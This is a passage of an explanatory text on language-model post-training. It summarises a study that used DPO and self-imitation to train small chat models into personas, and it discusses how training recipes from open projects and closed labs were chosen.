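DPO can also transfer a manner of speaking. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used it to give three small chat models 11 personas, including humorous, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones. For each persona they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution, for example, commits the assistant to gentle teasing and to joking about its own imperfections.

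The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and instructions to play the persona, and its replies became the chosen ones. The student answered the same prompts without a constitution, and its replies became the rejected ones. Some prompts came from a general dataset, and others were meant to bring out the persona. The loss included a KL penalty on each token and a small term, also used by the developers of Llama 3 in 2024, that raises the probability of the chosen replies.

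After DPO, each student generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, and was then trained to imitate them. To test how well the character persisted, Maiya and colleagues had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continue it. A classifier predicted the persona from the continuation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

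| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then imitation of the student's own text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone conveyed much of the character, but the student more often slipped back into its old voice when the conversation had begun in that voice. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the second stage helped because the student filled in details that the constitution left out. The long conversations may also have helped by giving the student practice at staying in character over several turns.

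A constitution combines many requirements, which the teacher balances as it writes. The stored pairs contain only the resulting replies, with no score for each requirement, yet the trained students agreed closely on the character as a whole. In one test, three models repeatedly chose which of two traits to adopt, from a list of about 150. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. This is good evidence that stored pairs, together with imitation, can convey the broad outline of a many-sided character. It is weaker evidence that they can convey an exact balance between requirements, which nobody measured.

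The pairs also mix the character with GLM's other habits. This would have mattered less if GLM had written both replies, one with the constitution and one without. Maiya and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a possible replacement for DPO but didn't try it.

### How much weight the recipes can bear

In these recipes, DPO uses little compute to teach the model a contrast between stored replies, and reinforcement learning then improves whatever a program or judge can score. But developers choose recipes under pressure of time and money, so including a stage is only weak evidence that it was the best option. Ettinger and colleagues worked out their recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters and quickly applied it to the larger one. They chose the DPO prompts using experiments without reasoning, which took less compute, and reused the smaller model's reinforcement learning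 data because they were short of time and compute.

Training settings don't always carry over between models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates for SFT and DPO than the Tülu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1.

These recipes are not fully independent. One laboratory produced Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and Limite 1B reused Olmo 3's preference pairs. The recipes may order their training stages the same way partly because their developers share data and habits.

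Other developers have left DPO out. According to Ettinger and colleagues, most of the recent open projects to build reasoning models included no preference training. On-policy distillation is another way to pass on a teacher's behaviour, and Song and Zheng list Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among their representative examples of it. A developer with access to a strong teacher's token probabilities could use on-policy distillation for much of what DPO does in Olmo 3.

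Closed laboratories publish much less about their training. Maiya and colleagues note that Anthropic trains its models' character with a method based on Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques replies against written principles, and that OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a published description of desired behaviour. Neither company has disclosed its full procedure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the assistants' character comes from training on stored pairs of replies and how much from scoring new replies during training.
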